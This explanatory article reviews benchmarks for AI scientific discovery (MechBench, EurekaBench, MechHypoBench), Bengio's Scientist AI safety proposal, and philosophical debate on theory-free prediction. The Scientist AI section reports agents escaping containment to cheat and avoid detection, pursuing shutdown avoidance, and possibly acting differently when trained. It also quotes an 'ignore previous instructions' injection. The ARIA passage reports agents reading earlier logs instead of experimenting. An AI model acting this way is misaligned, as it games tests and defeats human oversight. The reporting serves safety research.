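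Reading the papers helped most when the instructions asked for novelty, raising predictive accuracy from 34 to 61 percent. But the 61 percent covers only the predictions that somebody tested. The search found no relevant paper for 84 percent of these laws, so their accuracy is unknown. The 90 percent for the cautious laws is easier to achieve, because a law close to what researchers already believe will usually agree with the field's next papers. Jansen and colleagues point out that researchers publish successes more often than failures, which makes contradictions harder to find.

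The tutoring law shows how loose the check can be. The model examined 14 papers and gave the law a perfect score because it found support for two predictions and evidence against none. The evidence Jansen and colleagues print for both predictions is the same graph from one paper. It shows students reaching higher levels of thinking as the number of simulated companions rises to four, and lower levels beyond six. The first prediction was about the variety of characters and required a measurement of engagement or social presence. The model accepted the graph as support for it, although the graph shows neither the variety of characters nor either of those measurements.

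The novelty ratings need similar caution. In a closer analysis, language models checked 100 laws from each group against about 70 papers on each law's subject. They judged that 90 percent of the novel laws from papers described an effect missing from the 70 or so papers, compared with 36 percent of the cautious ones. A law could still repeat something in a paper outside that set.

GPT-4.1 also overestimated how often the predictions from its novel laws would hold. It estimated 76 percent for laws based on papers and 67 percent for laws written from memory, but the measured rates were 61 and 34 percent. Its estimates for the cautious laws were slightly too low.

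### The price of a test

Theorizer's theories cost about $0.26 each to generate with the papers and $0.04 from the language model's memory alone, so all 2,856 theories cost less than $750. Checking one law's predictions against later papers cost $0.39, and checking its novelty cost $2.46, more than nine times as much as generating a theory with the papers. These figures exclude experiments, which can take months and cost thousands of dollars.

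Few studies have measured how many AI proposals survive a proper test. Adam confirmed 12 new hypotheses out of 20, but they were all of one simple type and were all based on similar genes in other organisms. The rate was lower for CodeScientist, an earlier system by Jansen's group that runs its own computer experiments. Only 30 percent of its discoveries passed a human expert's code review and replication attempt. CodeScientist's experiments had already seemed to support all of these discoveries, so the rate for untested ideas could well be lower. The published successes of Co-Scientist and Robin don't provide such a rate, because people chose which proposals to test and left most untested.

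When tests are this expensive, choosing what to test matters a great deal. The tournaments in Co-Scientist and Robin favour the hypotheses with the most convincing case. Adam's early version favoured the experiments that would settle the most for their cost, which can lead to a different choice. If two hypotheses both predict that a drug will work, testing the drug can't separate them, however convincing they are. Auto-Psych can choose questions that separate its theories because each theory is a program that gives a probability for every answer. A hypothesis in prose often doesn't specify what each possible experiment should show, so somebody has to work that out before choosing experiments this way.

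King wants future systems to produce hypotheses whose quality is "determined by experiment rather than rhetorical plausibility". As Adam's creator, King has a stake in that view, but the tutoring law supports it. Researchers can also reduce the cost by testing agents on problems whose mechanism they already know, which lets them score every proposal immediately.

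## Tests in which the right mechanism is known

To score an AI system's explanations automatically, researchers need problems whose mechanism they know and the system doesn't. Published science supplies few of these. According to Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, real datasets rarely point to one fully specified mechanism. The answer key would therefore have to be the original paper's explanation, which may be incomplete or wrong, and the system may have been trained on that paper.

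Famous laws make the second problem worse, as they did in the tests of symbolic regression. Chauhan (2026) points out in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* that you can't tell from a correct answer whether the model inferred the law or recalled it.

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics, made by altering known physical laws so that reciting the textbook version gives a wrong answer. The tests that followed in September and October 2026 also require the mechanism behind the law.

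### MechBench

According to 机器之心, the Tsinghua group behind SRHarness built MechBench from 16 families of real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. They made scientifically meaningful changes to each until it was unfamiliar, then generated observations from the altered mechanisms and left out the internal quantities. This gave 512 problems, plus a core set of 80 for closer analysis. An agent sees the observations and some scientific background, and must return both the law and the mechanism.

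An enzyme that turns a substance into a product shows what the group has to check. The rate of production often follows the law VS/(K + S), where *S* is the concentration of the substance and *V* and *K* are constants. In the standard mechanism, the enzyme picks up a molecule of the substance, then either converts it or lets it go. This mechanism also determines something that the law doesn't mention, namely how much of the enzyme is holding a molecule at any moment. MechBench uses such internal quantities as *probes*. An agent gets credit for a mechanism only if it leads to the right values for them. (The example in the article is a planet's acceleration toward the Sun, which is part of Newton's mechanism but does not appear in Kepler's law.)

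Sometimes two mechanisms produce the same law. Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten assumed in 1913 that the enzyme picks up and releases molecules so quickly that the two processes stay in balance, which makes *K* a measure of how tightly the enzyme holds the substance. George Briggs and J. B. S. Haldane dropped the assumption in 1925, and in their version *K* also depends on the speed of conversion. Both versions give VS/(K + S), so measurements of the steady rate can't show which is right, and marking either one wrong would be unfair. The Tsinghua group therefore searched for equally plausible alternatives to each altered mechanism and excluded the ambiguous problems.

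Other tests have missed such cases. *LLM-IDEA* (2026) audited a published benchmark of simulated worlds in which a "fractional operator" earned a higher mark than an "ordinary power law". The fractional force is proportional to 1/r^(3 − 2α), which is an ordinary power law. When α is 0.5, it is an inverse-square force. The two answers described the same force, so no experiment could have told them apart.

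On MechBench's core set, the group ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex with two models:

| Model | Laws recovered | Mechanisms recovered | Mechanisms recovered when given the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.00% | 13.75% | 45.00% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.50% | 47.50% | not given |

The newer model, Astra, recovered twice as many laws as Sol and more than three times as many mechanisms. It also recovered more mechanisms than Sol did when Sol was given the correct law. But Astra missed the mechanism for 43 percent of the laws it got right, compared with 64 percent for Sol. Problems with more alterations were harder. On problems with five alterations, Astra recovered half of the laws but only 12.5 percent of the mechanisms.

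As the last column shows, giving Sol the law more than tripled its score for mechanisms, so much of its trouble was in finding the law. Working backwards from a law to its cause is a separate difficulty, because even with the law Sol failed on more than half of the core problems. It also failed on more than half of the full set of 512, recovering 49.02 percent of the mechanisms.

The percentages also imply that a few answers had the right mechanism but the wrong law. Astra recovered 38 mechanisms in the core set but gave a correct law for only 33 of them. Sol had one such case. Presumably, an agent can identify the parts of a mechanism correctly and then derive the wrong formula from them.

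### Right predictions from the wrong force

Chauhan's study compares predictions with mechanisms rather than with laws. It pairs familiar simulated worlds with altered versions. In the altered gravity world, for example, the force is inversely proportional to distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2. An AI agent running on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, receives a table of observations with neutral variable names and returns an equation.

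A program then uses the equation to predict the rest of the same motion and a second motion that starts differently. The equation passes if both errors are below 10 percent of a fixed scale. A separate program checks whether the equation has the right form. This test is narrower than MechBench because "mechanism" here means little more than the form of the force.

In the drag twin, air resistance grows with speed to the power 1.6 instead of in direct proportion to it. All five of the agent's equations passed the prediction test, but only one had the right form. In one run, the agent's analysis suggested a power of about 1.54, but the agent chose direct proportion because it was simpler. That equation's errors, 2.3 and 8.4 percent, were low enough to pass. An equation with the wrong form can still predict well here because drag brings moving objects to rest under either rule, so their paths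 can be similar.

The gravity twin gave the opposite result. Four of the five equations had the right form, but only one passed the prediction test. In one run, the agent noticed that the orbit did not close and its long axis slowly turned. An inverse-square force from a single star can't cause this, so the agent rejected Newton's law and estimated a power of 2.30. Small errors in the other constants probably added up over many orbits and put the predicted planet in the wrong place. Chauhan offers this explanation but has not tested it.

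Only 22 of Chauhan's 60 planned runs had produced graded results when the paper appeared. Of the 20 in altered worlds, 8 passed the prediction test and 5 recovered the mechanism. Only two were in familiar worlds, so the study can't show whether the agent failed because it knew the textbook law too well. It does show that an agent can pass the prediction test without recovering the mechanism, and vice versa.

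The runs also exposed a mistake in the answer key. In a world meant to test conservation laws, agents kept finding a conserved quantity that Chauhan had not intended to include. The data supported their answer almost perfectly. Chauhan kept those runs in the totals but drew no conclusions from them about mechanisms.

### Hypotheses in words

Co-Scientist and similar systems propose mechanisms in prose, which a program can't check the way it checks an equation. Xie and colleagues built MechHypoBench, a set of 300 tasks from 14 scientific fields, to score such hypotheses by their consequences.

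The researchers took mechanisms from 244 published papers and wrote each one as a network of processes with specific equations. They paired each mechanism with a real dataset collected for another purpose. Columns of the dataset filled four roles. In the paper's chemistry example, these were the concentration of a reactant, the state of the catalyst's surface, the catalyst's earlier treatment, and the stage of the reaction. The mechanism's equations determined the outcome for each row, and a program added noise. The conditions were therefore as uneven as in real research, but the researchers knew exactly what produced the outcomes. They replaced labels that could give clues to the mechanism with neutral ones.

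The agent analyses part of the data and writes a hypothesis. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, reads the hypothesis without seeing the data. For pairs of conditions that differ in one respect, it judges whether the hypothesis implies that the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same. The score is the share of these judgments that match the real mechanism.

| Hypothesis | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
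|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| True mechanism, in words only | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 with GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.2% | 43.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| Mismatched hypothesis | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| No hypothesis | 16.7% | 16.8% |

On the hard tasks, most agents scored lower than a hypothesis taken from a different task. But agents sometimes returned no valid answer, and Xie and colleagues scored those tasks as if there were no hypothesis. The mismatched hypotheses also led to more confident mistakes, and every agent outperformed them on a second measure that penalizes such mistakes.

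Xie and colleagues sorted the tasks into easy and hard with a simple predictor that follows each factor's trend separately and ignores how the factors combine. On the easy tasks, it got at least seven in ten comparisons right, which is better than any agent's average. This comparison favors the predictor, since tasks were classed as easy if it did well on them. A written hypothesis also loses some accuracy when another model interprets it, as the scores for the true mechanism in words show. Still, agents with access to the same data often failed to write down trends that this very simple method could find. On the hard tasks, the trends are misleading and the predictor got at most four in ten comparisons right, so Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had found some of the real structure.

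A further experiment suggests that the agents had overlooked patterns in their data. When the researchers gave them a summary of how the outcomes varied, scores rose by 10 percentage points, even though the summary contained no new observations. Telling agents to keep careful notes of their own findings added only about 2 points, since notes can't include what an agent has overlooked. AI-Scientist-v2, which was designed for research, did slightly worse than the general-purpose Codex with the same model.

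### EurekaBench

MechHypoBench gives the agent a fixed set of observations, but scientists also decide what to measure. In *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents run their own experiments on scientific simulators. The 26 problems come from current research in neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, geophysics, computer science and chemistry. Scientists have only partly solved them, so the answer key lists what a good mechanism should explain.

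One problem concerns the floating ice shelves of Antarctica. The agent starts from puzzling observations of how the ice flows, and has four hours, one powerful graphics processor and up to 1,000 steps to investigate. It submits a written mechanism, a program that implements it, and a log of its experiments. Geng and colleagues score the submission in three ways:

- Does the mechanism respect basic scientific constraints?
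- How accurately does the program predict held-out data?
- How many of the experts' questions does the mechanism answer? For the ice shelf there are nine, including why ice deforms differently when something squeezes it and when something stretches it. The whole benchmark has 306.

Two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, judge the first and third. Both models can run the simulator to check what follows from a mechanism. For comparison, Geng and colleagues scored the best solutions human scientists had found so far.

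| | Prediction | Experts' questions | Problems with a constraint violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% | 17 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the human solutions but answered far fewer of the questions. Experts who read the logs saw agents treating a good fit as an explanation. In a task about how an animal forages, an agent adjusted the strengths of the connections between neurons until the simulation gave the target response, and presented the adjusted numbers as the mechanism. In a task about a fusion reactor, Claude Fable 5.1 noted that one of its results might be a numerical artefact of the simulation, but didn't run the experiment that would have tested this. Agents did reject some hypotheses that their evidence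 contradicted.

The gap is partly due to how Geng and colleagues designed the test. Many of the questions come from the human scientists' own findings, which gives their solutions an advantage. An agent that discovers something else valuable gets no credit for it. The scientists also had far longer than four hours.

Other features of the test favour the agents. When the judges could not use the simulator, Claude Fable 5.1's score on the questions fell from 42.4 to 22.7 percent, so nearly half of its credit depended on work the judges did. The experts also found some of the judges' marks too generous. One expert, a fusion scientist, thought Claude Fable 5.1's submission was the best of those they had read, but closer to a master's student's work than a researcher's.

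Some of the difference comes from what the agents try to achieve. On two problems, Geng and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.1 the experts' questions in advance. Its answers to those questions then contributed 32.5 percentage points more to its overall score on one problem and 15.8 more on the other. The higher scores show that the agent could find more than it had been looking for, but they don't represent normal research, because a scientist facing a new phenomenon isn't given such questions.

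Progress also looks much slower on EurekaBench than on MechBench. GPT-6 Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol for mechanisms on MechBench, but only 3.5 points higher on the experts' questions in EurekaBench. This may be because each MechBench problem has a single answer that can be determined from the data, whereas EurekaBench also tests whether an agent chooses useful experiments and keeps asking questions after it has a good fit. The pace also differs between developers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 26.9 percent on the experts' questions, and the newer Claude Opus 5 scored 36.2 percent.

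### Old texts and leaked answers

Researchers could use a real mechanism instead of an invented one by training a language model only on text from before a discovery and then asking it to make the discovery. Max Planck's radiation formula would suit such a test. He presented it in October 1900, and in December he derived it by assuming that energy comes in discrete packets. A model trained only on text from before October 1900 could receive the radiation measurements and try to find first the law and then the explanation.

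A model trained only on old texts could be tested on a real mechanism that is now well known, but it is hard to keep later knowledge out. A scanned book from 1890 may have a preface from 1950, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Developers who use a modern language model to teach the old one how to answer questions can also pass on modern ideas. Researchers can even give away part of the answer in the way they pose the question. In 1900 it wasn't obvious that the radiation of hot bodies would overturn physics, so a researcher who gives the model exactly those measurements has already made one of the important choices for it.

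A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1900 than from the internet age, so the model would be weaker than current ones at everything, including reasoning. It might miss Planck's idea for that reason alone.

Leaks affect the newer tests too. Geng and colleagues blocked access to the papers behind their problems, but the models may have seen those papers in training. ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for ambitious research, describes a simpler leak in a test of an AI scientist called Albert. When logs of earlier attempts were visible, agents sometimes tried to read them instead of working out the rules from new experiments. The testers now isolate each run and restrict its memory.

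### Invented mechanisms and natural ones

Albert works in virtual worlds whose rules the testers have changed. ARIA's *Can an AI scientist really discover knowledge* says the results measure "scientific search behaviour under controlled hidden rules", not discovery in the real world. The same caution applies to MechBench, although its mechanisms are based on real ones.

The most important difference between these tests and scientific research is that a fair test needs one right answer. MechBench's designers removed the problems in which rival mechanisms fit the data equally well, but scientists still face such problems. *Position*, a paper presented at a machine-learning conference, argues that they are normal in the complicated observational data where machine learning does best. A scientist has to notice when the data fit several mechanisms and look for a new kind of measurement, while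 an agent on MechBench can assume that the data are sufficient.

The altered mechanisms also consist of familiar parts. An agent has to combine forces, reactions and flows in new ways, but it doesn't have to invent a concept as new as Planck's packets of energy. A perfect score on MechBench would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could make that kind of discovery.

The tests may be too harsh in other respects. Chauhan notes that prior knowledge normally helps scientists by narrowing the search. The altered worlds deliberately penalize it, so an agent that does badly in them could still be useful in a laboratory. Some invented systems may also make little scientific sense. Human reviewers of MechHypoBench found enough problems that Xie and colleagues rebuilt 17 of its mechanisms.

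A formula can fit data well without describing what produced them in the real world as well as in invented ones. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) includes a task on how gold absorbs neutrons, which it does especially strongly at certain energies, called resonances. Of the fourteen models in the study, Qwen3.7-Max found the formula that fitted best, but its formula included a second resonance, near 47 electronvolts, that was not in the data. The researchers also checked each formula against a list of scientific requirements, and this one scored zero.

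## Scientist AI: a safety proposal built on explanatory theories

Co-Scientist and Robin propose hypotheses to speed up research. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, thinks building AI around explicit theories would also make it safer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. In June 2025, Bengio launched the institute LawZero in Montreal to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) revises the design and adds a mathematical argument for its safety.

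The proposal responds to the risks of *agents*, AI systems that plan and act to achieve goals. Developers train agents partly by rewarding results and partly by having them imitate the writing of humans, who have goals of their own. Avoiding shutdown and gaining resources help with almost any goal, so a capable agent might pursue them even if nobody asked it to. Bengio's September 2026 blog post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* cites recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection.

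In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system can be dangerous in this way only if it has intelligence, the means to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program, for instance, prefers winning to losing. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it would act only by answering questions with probabilities and would have no preferences about what happens.

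### Averaging over theories

The 2025 design has two parts. The *world model* generates theories that explain the observations. Each theory consists of statements about what causes what. The *inference machine* answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories.

A theory's probability given the data is proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood. The prior is its probability before anyone looks at the data, and it halves with every extra bit of information needed to state the theory. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the theory is true.

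Suppose a company asks whether a new drug will damage a patient's heart. Theory A, in which the drug affects only the liver, gives a 0.01 chance of damage. Theory B adds that the drug also blocks a protein in heart muscle, and gives a 0.4 chance. If B takes two more bits to state, its prior is a quarter of A's. If it also makes the laboratory data 1.7 times as likely, the ratio of B's probability to A's is 1.7/4, so A has a probability of about 0.7 and B about 0.3. The average is

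0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.127

A rule that blocks any risk above 5 percent would stop the drug. A system that used only the favoured theory would estimate the risk at 1 percent and allow the drug. Ordinary training can produce such a system, because it doesn't penalise a network for relying on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well. Averaging over the explanations makes the risk estimate account for the uncertainty about which one is right.

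The theories also help in choosing what to test next. Suppose an experiment on heart cells has a 0.01 chance of showing damage if A is true and a 0.4 chance if B is true. If damage appears, B's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.94. If it doesn't, B's probability falls to 0.21. Scientist AI would suggest the experiments expected to reduce the uncertainty most, and people could carry them out.

An average can still be low when only an improbable theory predicts danger. If B had a probability of 0.02 and predicted that damage was certain, the average would be 3 percent and the drug would pass. Catastrophic harms would require a far lower threshold, but that would block more harmless actions.

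This kind of check, called a *guardrail*, could also screen the actions of other AI systems. In the 2026 paper, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if the system withholds it. If the patient had a 1 percent chance of heart damage without the drug, a 12.7 percent chance with it would raise the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 7, a 14-fold increase. The comparison is valid only if withholding the answer is the cautious choice, which it would not be for a patient who will die without the drug.

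### What people say and what is true

Language models learn what people tend to write. If the training text contains the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", that shows only that somebody wrote it. Scientist AI would separate the fact that somebody wrote the sentence from the claim it makes, and estimate the probability that the claim is true.

To prepare the data for this, Bengio and colleagues propose a step they call *contextualization*. Their example is a claim by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The data would record only that this claim appeared on the society's website in 2025. The claim itself becomes a hypothesis, which is compared with others on how well it explains all the data. It explains why stones fall, but not why the Moon goes round the Earth. Direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of computer programs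 are recorded as facts.

The separation should make the system less likely to adopt the goals in its training text. The system treats a threat or flattery as evidence about whoever wrote it and has no reason to imitate it. The authors also expect some protection against hidden commands. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the system would record that the page contains them and would not obey them. An attacker who could corrupt the contextualization might still succeed.

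Explicit statements also give people something to dispute. In the drug example, 0.12 of the 0.127 comes from the claim about heart muscle, so a sceptical chemist knows which claim to test. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to a question. A neural network called the Predictor then gives each statement a probability, and the final answer depends on those probabilities. LawZero describes this arrangement as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator".

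But the Predictor can also answer without the Explainer, and then it is a black box trained to give honest probabilities. Even with the Explainer, it averages over small sets of relevant statements rather than complete theories of the world. The newer design is therefore easier to build, but it makes less use of the explicit theories that distinguished the original.

### The cost of considering every theory

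The exact average can be calculated only for small problems. There are about 4 × 10¹⁸ ways to connect just ten variables with cause-and-effect arrows without forming a loop, and a theory also has to specify what each arrow does. Bengio and colleagues therefore proposed training one neural network to generate theories in proportion to their probability, and another to approximate the average.

The second network could learn from imaginary cases that the theories generate, so computing power would limit its training more than data would. The authors compare this to the game of Go, whose rules fit on a page. Playing well takes a large network, which can learn from games it plays against itself. Programmers supply the rules of Go, however, and the authors acknowledge that this approach has generally worked less well when a system has to learn the rules too. As of early 2025, researchers had used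 the theory-generating methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

A generator can also miss a good theory. In the proposal's analogy, the search is like trying to find all the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. If the generator never proposed theory B, the system would put the drug's risk at 1 percent, and nothing in the answer would reveal the omission. One suggested remedy is to supply every theory that human scientists have proposed, but this helps only when somebody has already thought of the right one. Current language models can't be relied on to propose the missing theories. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, recovered fewer than half of the mechanisms in MechBench's core set.

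The 2026 paper assumes that with enough training the Predictor will come close to the correct probabilities for nearly all the questions people ask, but it doesn't show that the computation is feasible. Until the Predictor reaches that accuracy, the authors recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when the uncertainty is large. The correct probabilities are the best estimates from the available data, so even a perfect Predictor could overlook a hazard if the data contain no evidence of it.

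### Readable theories and unreadable answers

Because Scientist AI prefers short theories, its theories should tend to be ones that people can read, since scientists also look for compact statements of cause and effect. Limited computing power should lead it to theories at a practical scale. Quantum physics applies to every molecule, but calculating a large molecule's behaviour from it takes so much computation that the system would do better with the approximations of chemistry.

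Some phenomena may have no compact theory. For these, Bengio and colleagues say the generator could include a fitted machine-learning model in a theory as a last resort. If protein folding is such a phenomenon, the relevant part of Scientist AI might look much like AlphaFold.

The inference machine's answers would often be hard to interpret even when the theories were clear. The paper compares this to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges a real stream by intuition. It proposes letting users ask for increasingly detailed reasons, though this would be slower than accepting the answer.

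The statements also might not mean what they appear to mean. A network might learn to treat "X is true" as "an educated person would say X", since the two agree on most subjects and differ only where educated people are wrong. Bengio and colleagues argue that facts usually give the shorter explanation, because a single fact can account for measurements, translations and remarks by many different authors. This is plausible for the Earth's orbit, but less so for subjects with few measurements and much opinion. Bengio and colleagues treat it as an assumption to test. They also accept that a network may contain knowledge it can't express in words, so its explanations could leave out something important.

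### How goals might get in

A system with no built-in goals could acquire a goal from its training. For example, if developers rewarded a forecaster for being right about the future, it could improve its score by making the world more predictable. To avoid this, LawZero proposes *consequence-invariant training*, in which developers fix the data in advance and score the Predictor only on how well it accounts for that data. They never favour one version of the Predictor because of what happened after people used its answers. The Predictor could still predict the effects of its own answers, but training would give it no reason to prefer some effects to others.

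Self-fulfilling forecasts need separate treatment. Suppose a system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces a 5 percent chance, customers stay calm and the chance is 5 percent. If it announces 90 percent, they withdraw their money and the chance is 90 percent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so a hidden preference could determine which one the system announces. In the 2026 design, ordinary program code outside the Predictor chooses between them using written rules that people can inspect, such as a rule to choose the less harmful forecast.

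A theory might also contain a hidden agenda. The 2025 paper argues that an agenda makes a theory longer, and ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less probable.

The remaining possibility is bad luck. Training starts from random weights, so it might produce a network that fits the data well but underestimates certain dangers. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on this:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

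To find *R*, one would group randomly initialized Predictors by training error and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes a few lines if one assumes that *C* is finite, so the main question is whether both numbers are small.

The argument for *C* is that training never rewards harmful effects and so has no tendency to select dangerous Predictors. The argument for *R* uses the example of a guardrail monitoring a mental-health chatbot. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 crucial replies to each, or 10,000 in all. If each error had a probability of 1 in 100 and the errors were independent, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

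The figure makes the danger look much rarer than it may be, because a network's errors often have a common cause. The authors offer it only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't require the errors to be independent. But one mistaken belief, such as that a certain kind of encouragement is harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors at once. The authors reply that a mistake this broad would usually conflict with the data and raise the training error. They concede that their estimate could fail if harmful errors hardly affect the training error. Nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

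### Users who want an agent

People could also add goals themselves by asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some aim, carrying out the answer, reporting the result and asking again. A short program could run this loop automatically. The 2026 theorem doesn't cover deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but they say that technical measures alone won't be enough and call for laws and treaties. *AI Safety* (2026) likewise treats Scientist AI as one layer of protection that needs independent verification and operational controls around it.

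The proposal also faces a commercial problem, because companies want agents that complete tasks and they improve them by rewarding success, a method LawZero rules out for the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues answer that ordinary code around the Predictor could search databases, run simulations and carry out plans, with the goals written where people can inspect them. They leave the design of such an agent to later work. They also argue, but have not tested, that the Predictor could in principle match a language model of the same size, because contextualized data contain everything in the original text.

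According to the 2025 paper, Scientist AI has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find a way around it. LawZero would have to train the full version from scratch, because existing language models have already learned to imitate people. In the meantime, the 2025 plan proposes adapting existing language models to estimate risks and give short explanations. This would be quicker but would keep some of the tendencies that the full design is meant to avoid.

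### Experiments still to come

The 2026 paper is entirely theoretical, and it sets out what contextualization must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. LawZero has published an experiment on a related risk. Its researchers disturbed the internal numbers of language models with 8 to 32 billion weights while the models processed a sentence. The models could identify the disturbed sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of these disturbances during training, so a model might be able to tell when it is being trained and behave differently. The experiment used ordinary language models, so it doesn't show whether Scientist AI would work.

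Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the proposal directly by continuing an existing language model's training on contextualized data with the new objective, then checking whether safety and accuracy improve. They also suggest asking a trained Predictor pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask if a claim is true or if somebody made it. If the Predictor gave the same probability to "the Earth is accelerating upward" and "the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is accelerating upward", contextualization would have failed.

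## Whether prediction without a theory can be trusted

Scientist AI rests on the assumption that people can check an AI system more easily when it states its theories. Philosophers and scientists disagree about how much science needs such theories, now that systems without theories predict so well. Part of the dispute is about what the predictions are for. A ship's captain avoiding tomorrow's hurricane needs an accurate forecast, while a city planning sea walls for a warmer climate also needs a reason to think the forecasting method will still work in that climate.

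### The case for relying on a track record

Scientists have long treated simplicity as a sign of truth. In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, the philosopher of science Winsberg argues that this habit suits only some parts of nature. Effects at different scales don't separate in a folding protein as they do in a planet's orbit, so Winsberg sees no reason to expect a few simple laws of folding. If there are none, a biologist who waits for them before using AlphaFold could end up never using it.

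People already rely on things they can't fully explain. Zakharova's *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* gives the example of paracetamol, which doctors know reduces fever although they don't know exactly how. It also cites the philosophers Durán and Formanek, who argued in 2018 that a belief based on a computer simulation is justified if the simulation reliably gives true results. On this view, a predictor is like an instrument, and its users need to know how often it is right.

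Even where no simple theory exists, only tests can show that a predictor is reliable, and they leave some uncertainty. If a predictor makes no serious errors in 300 test cases, its rate of serious errors could still be 1 percent, because a system with that rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones.

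The comparison with instruments also partly supports those who distrust prediction without a theory. A mercury thermometer stops working below about −39 °C because mercury freezes there. Its maker knows this from the properties of mercury and can warn users in advance. A neural network's developers usually have to find its limits by testing it.

### The case for theories

Shalyt and colleagues argue that models that predict without explaining are harder to supervise, falsify and verify, and that their limits are harder to map. They cite the philosopher Mario Bunge, who wrote that a theory relating only inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles" that people can question or prove wrong. When a purely predictive model fails, its developers can retrain it, but they have no stated assumption to reject.

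The claim about falsification needs a qualification. Anyone can show that a weather forecast was wrong by checking the weather, but it is much harder to tell what one wrong forecast implies about the next. With Newton's theory, an error in the Earth's estimated mass pointed to an error in the value used for the solar parallax, which made every other result that used that value suspect.

A predictor can also be useful without identifying the cause. Djajadikerta's *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes William Farr's study of London's 1849 cholera outbreak. Farr found that deaths fell steeply with height above the Thames, and thought that poisonous air collected on low ground. In fact, low-lying districts were closer to the contaminated river. Farr's rule could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, and an AI trained on the same records might have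 done even better. But anyone who used the rule to choose a remedy would have tried to clean the air. The records did not include microbes in the water, so fitting them more accurately could not have revealed the cause.

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* argues that a theory compresses many observations into a description short enough for a person to remember and apply elsewhere. When Newton's theory replaced Earth-centred astronomy, the article says, predictions of planetary positions barely improved, but the same theory also covered tides and falling apples.

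The article concedes that the pleasure of understanding won't persuade the public to pay for it. The main US science agencies receive about 250 times as much money as the national arts endowment because people expect practical benefits. If predictors deliver drugs and treatments, most people may not miss the theories. Shalyt and colleagues also accept that a model can be extremely useful even when its account of the world is wrong. For example, ancient and medieval scholars described refraction quite accurately while misunderstanding how vision works.

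### Knowledge that no person has

Zakharova turns the dispute into three claims, each plausible by itself, and argues that AlphaFold's success forces us to give one up:

1. AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
2. An unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from theories, laws or mechanisms that are themselves scientific knowledge.
3. Scientific knowledge can't be strongly opaque, meaning that no person has it or any way of getting at it.

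The first claim fits what biologists do. They use structures from AlphaFold's database to design molecules, and often run no experiment until they test those molecules much later. Zakharova considers two objections to calling this knowledge. One is that someone holding one of a million lottery tickets can be almost sure of losing but doesn't know it before the draw. The other is that if a "science guru" had an excellent record of predicting Nobel-winning discoveries, nobody would say the guru's latest prediction was already a discovery.

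Zakharova keeps the first two claims and rejects the third. On this account, AlphaFold differs from the guru because it has implicitly learned a general principle of folding. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, Zakharova treats science as a collective enterprise that can have knowledge no individual has, provided that knowledge plays the right part in further research.

This solution depends on AlphaFold having learned such a principle, which Zakharova largely assumes. The tests on altered proteins, in which AlphaFold 3 often left a molecule in a binding site that could no longer hold it, suggest that it has learned something narrower. If AlphaFold has not learned a general principle, then under the second claim its unconfirmed predictions would not count as knowledge, however accurate they were. They would still be useful to a chemist deciding whether to make a molecule, who needs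 to know how likely the predicted structure is to be right.

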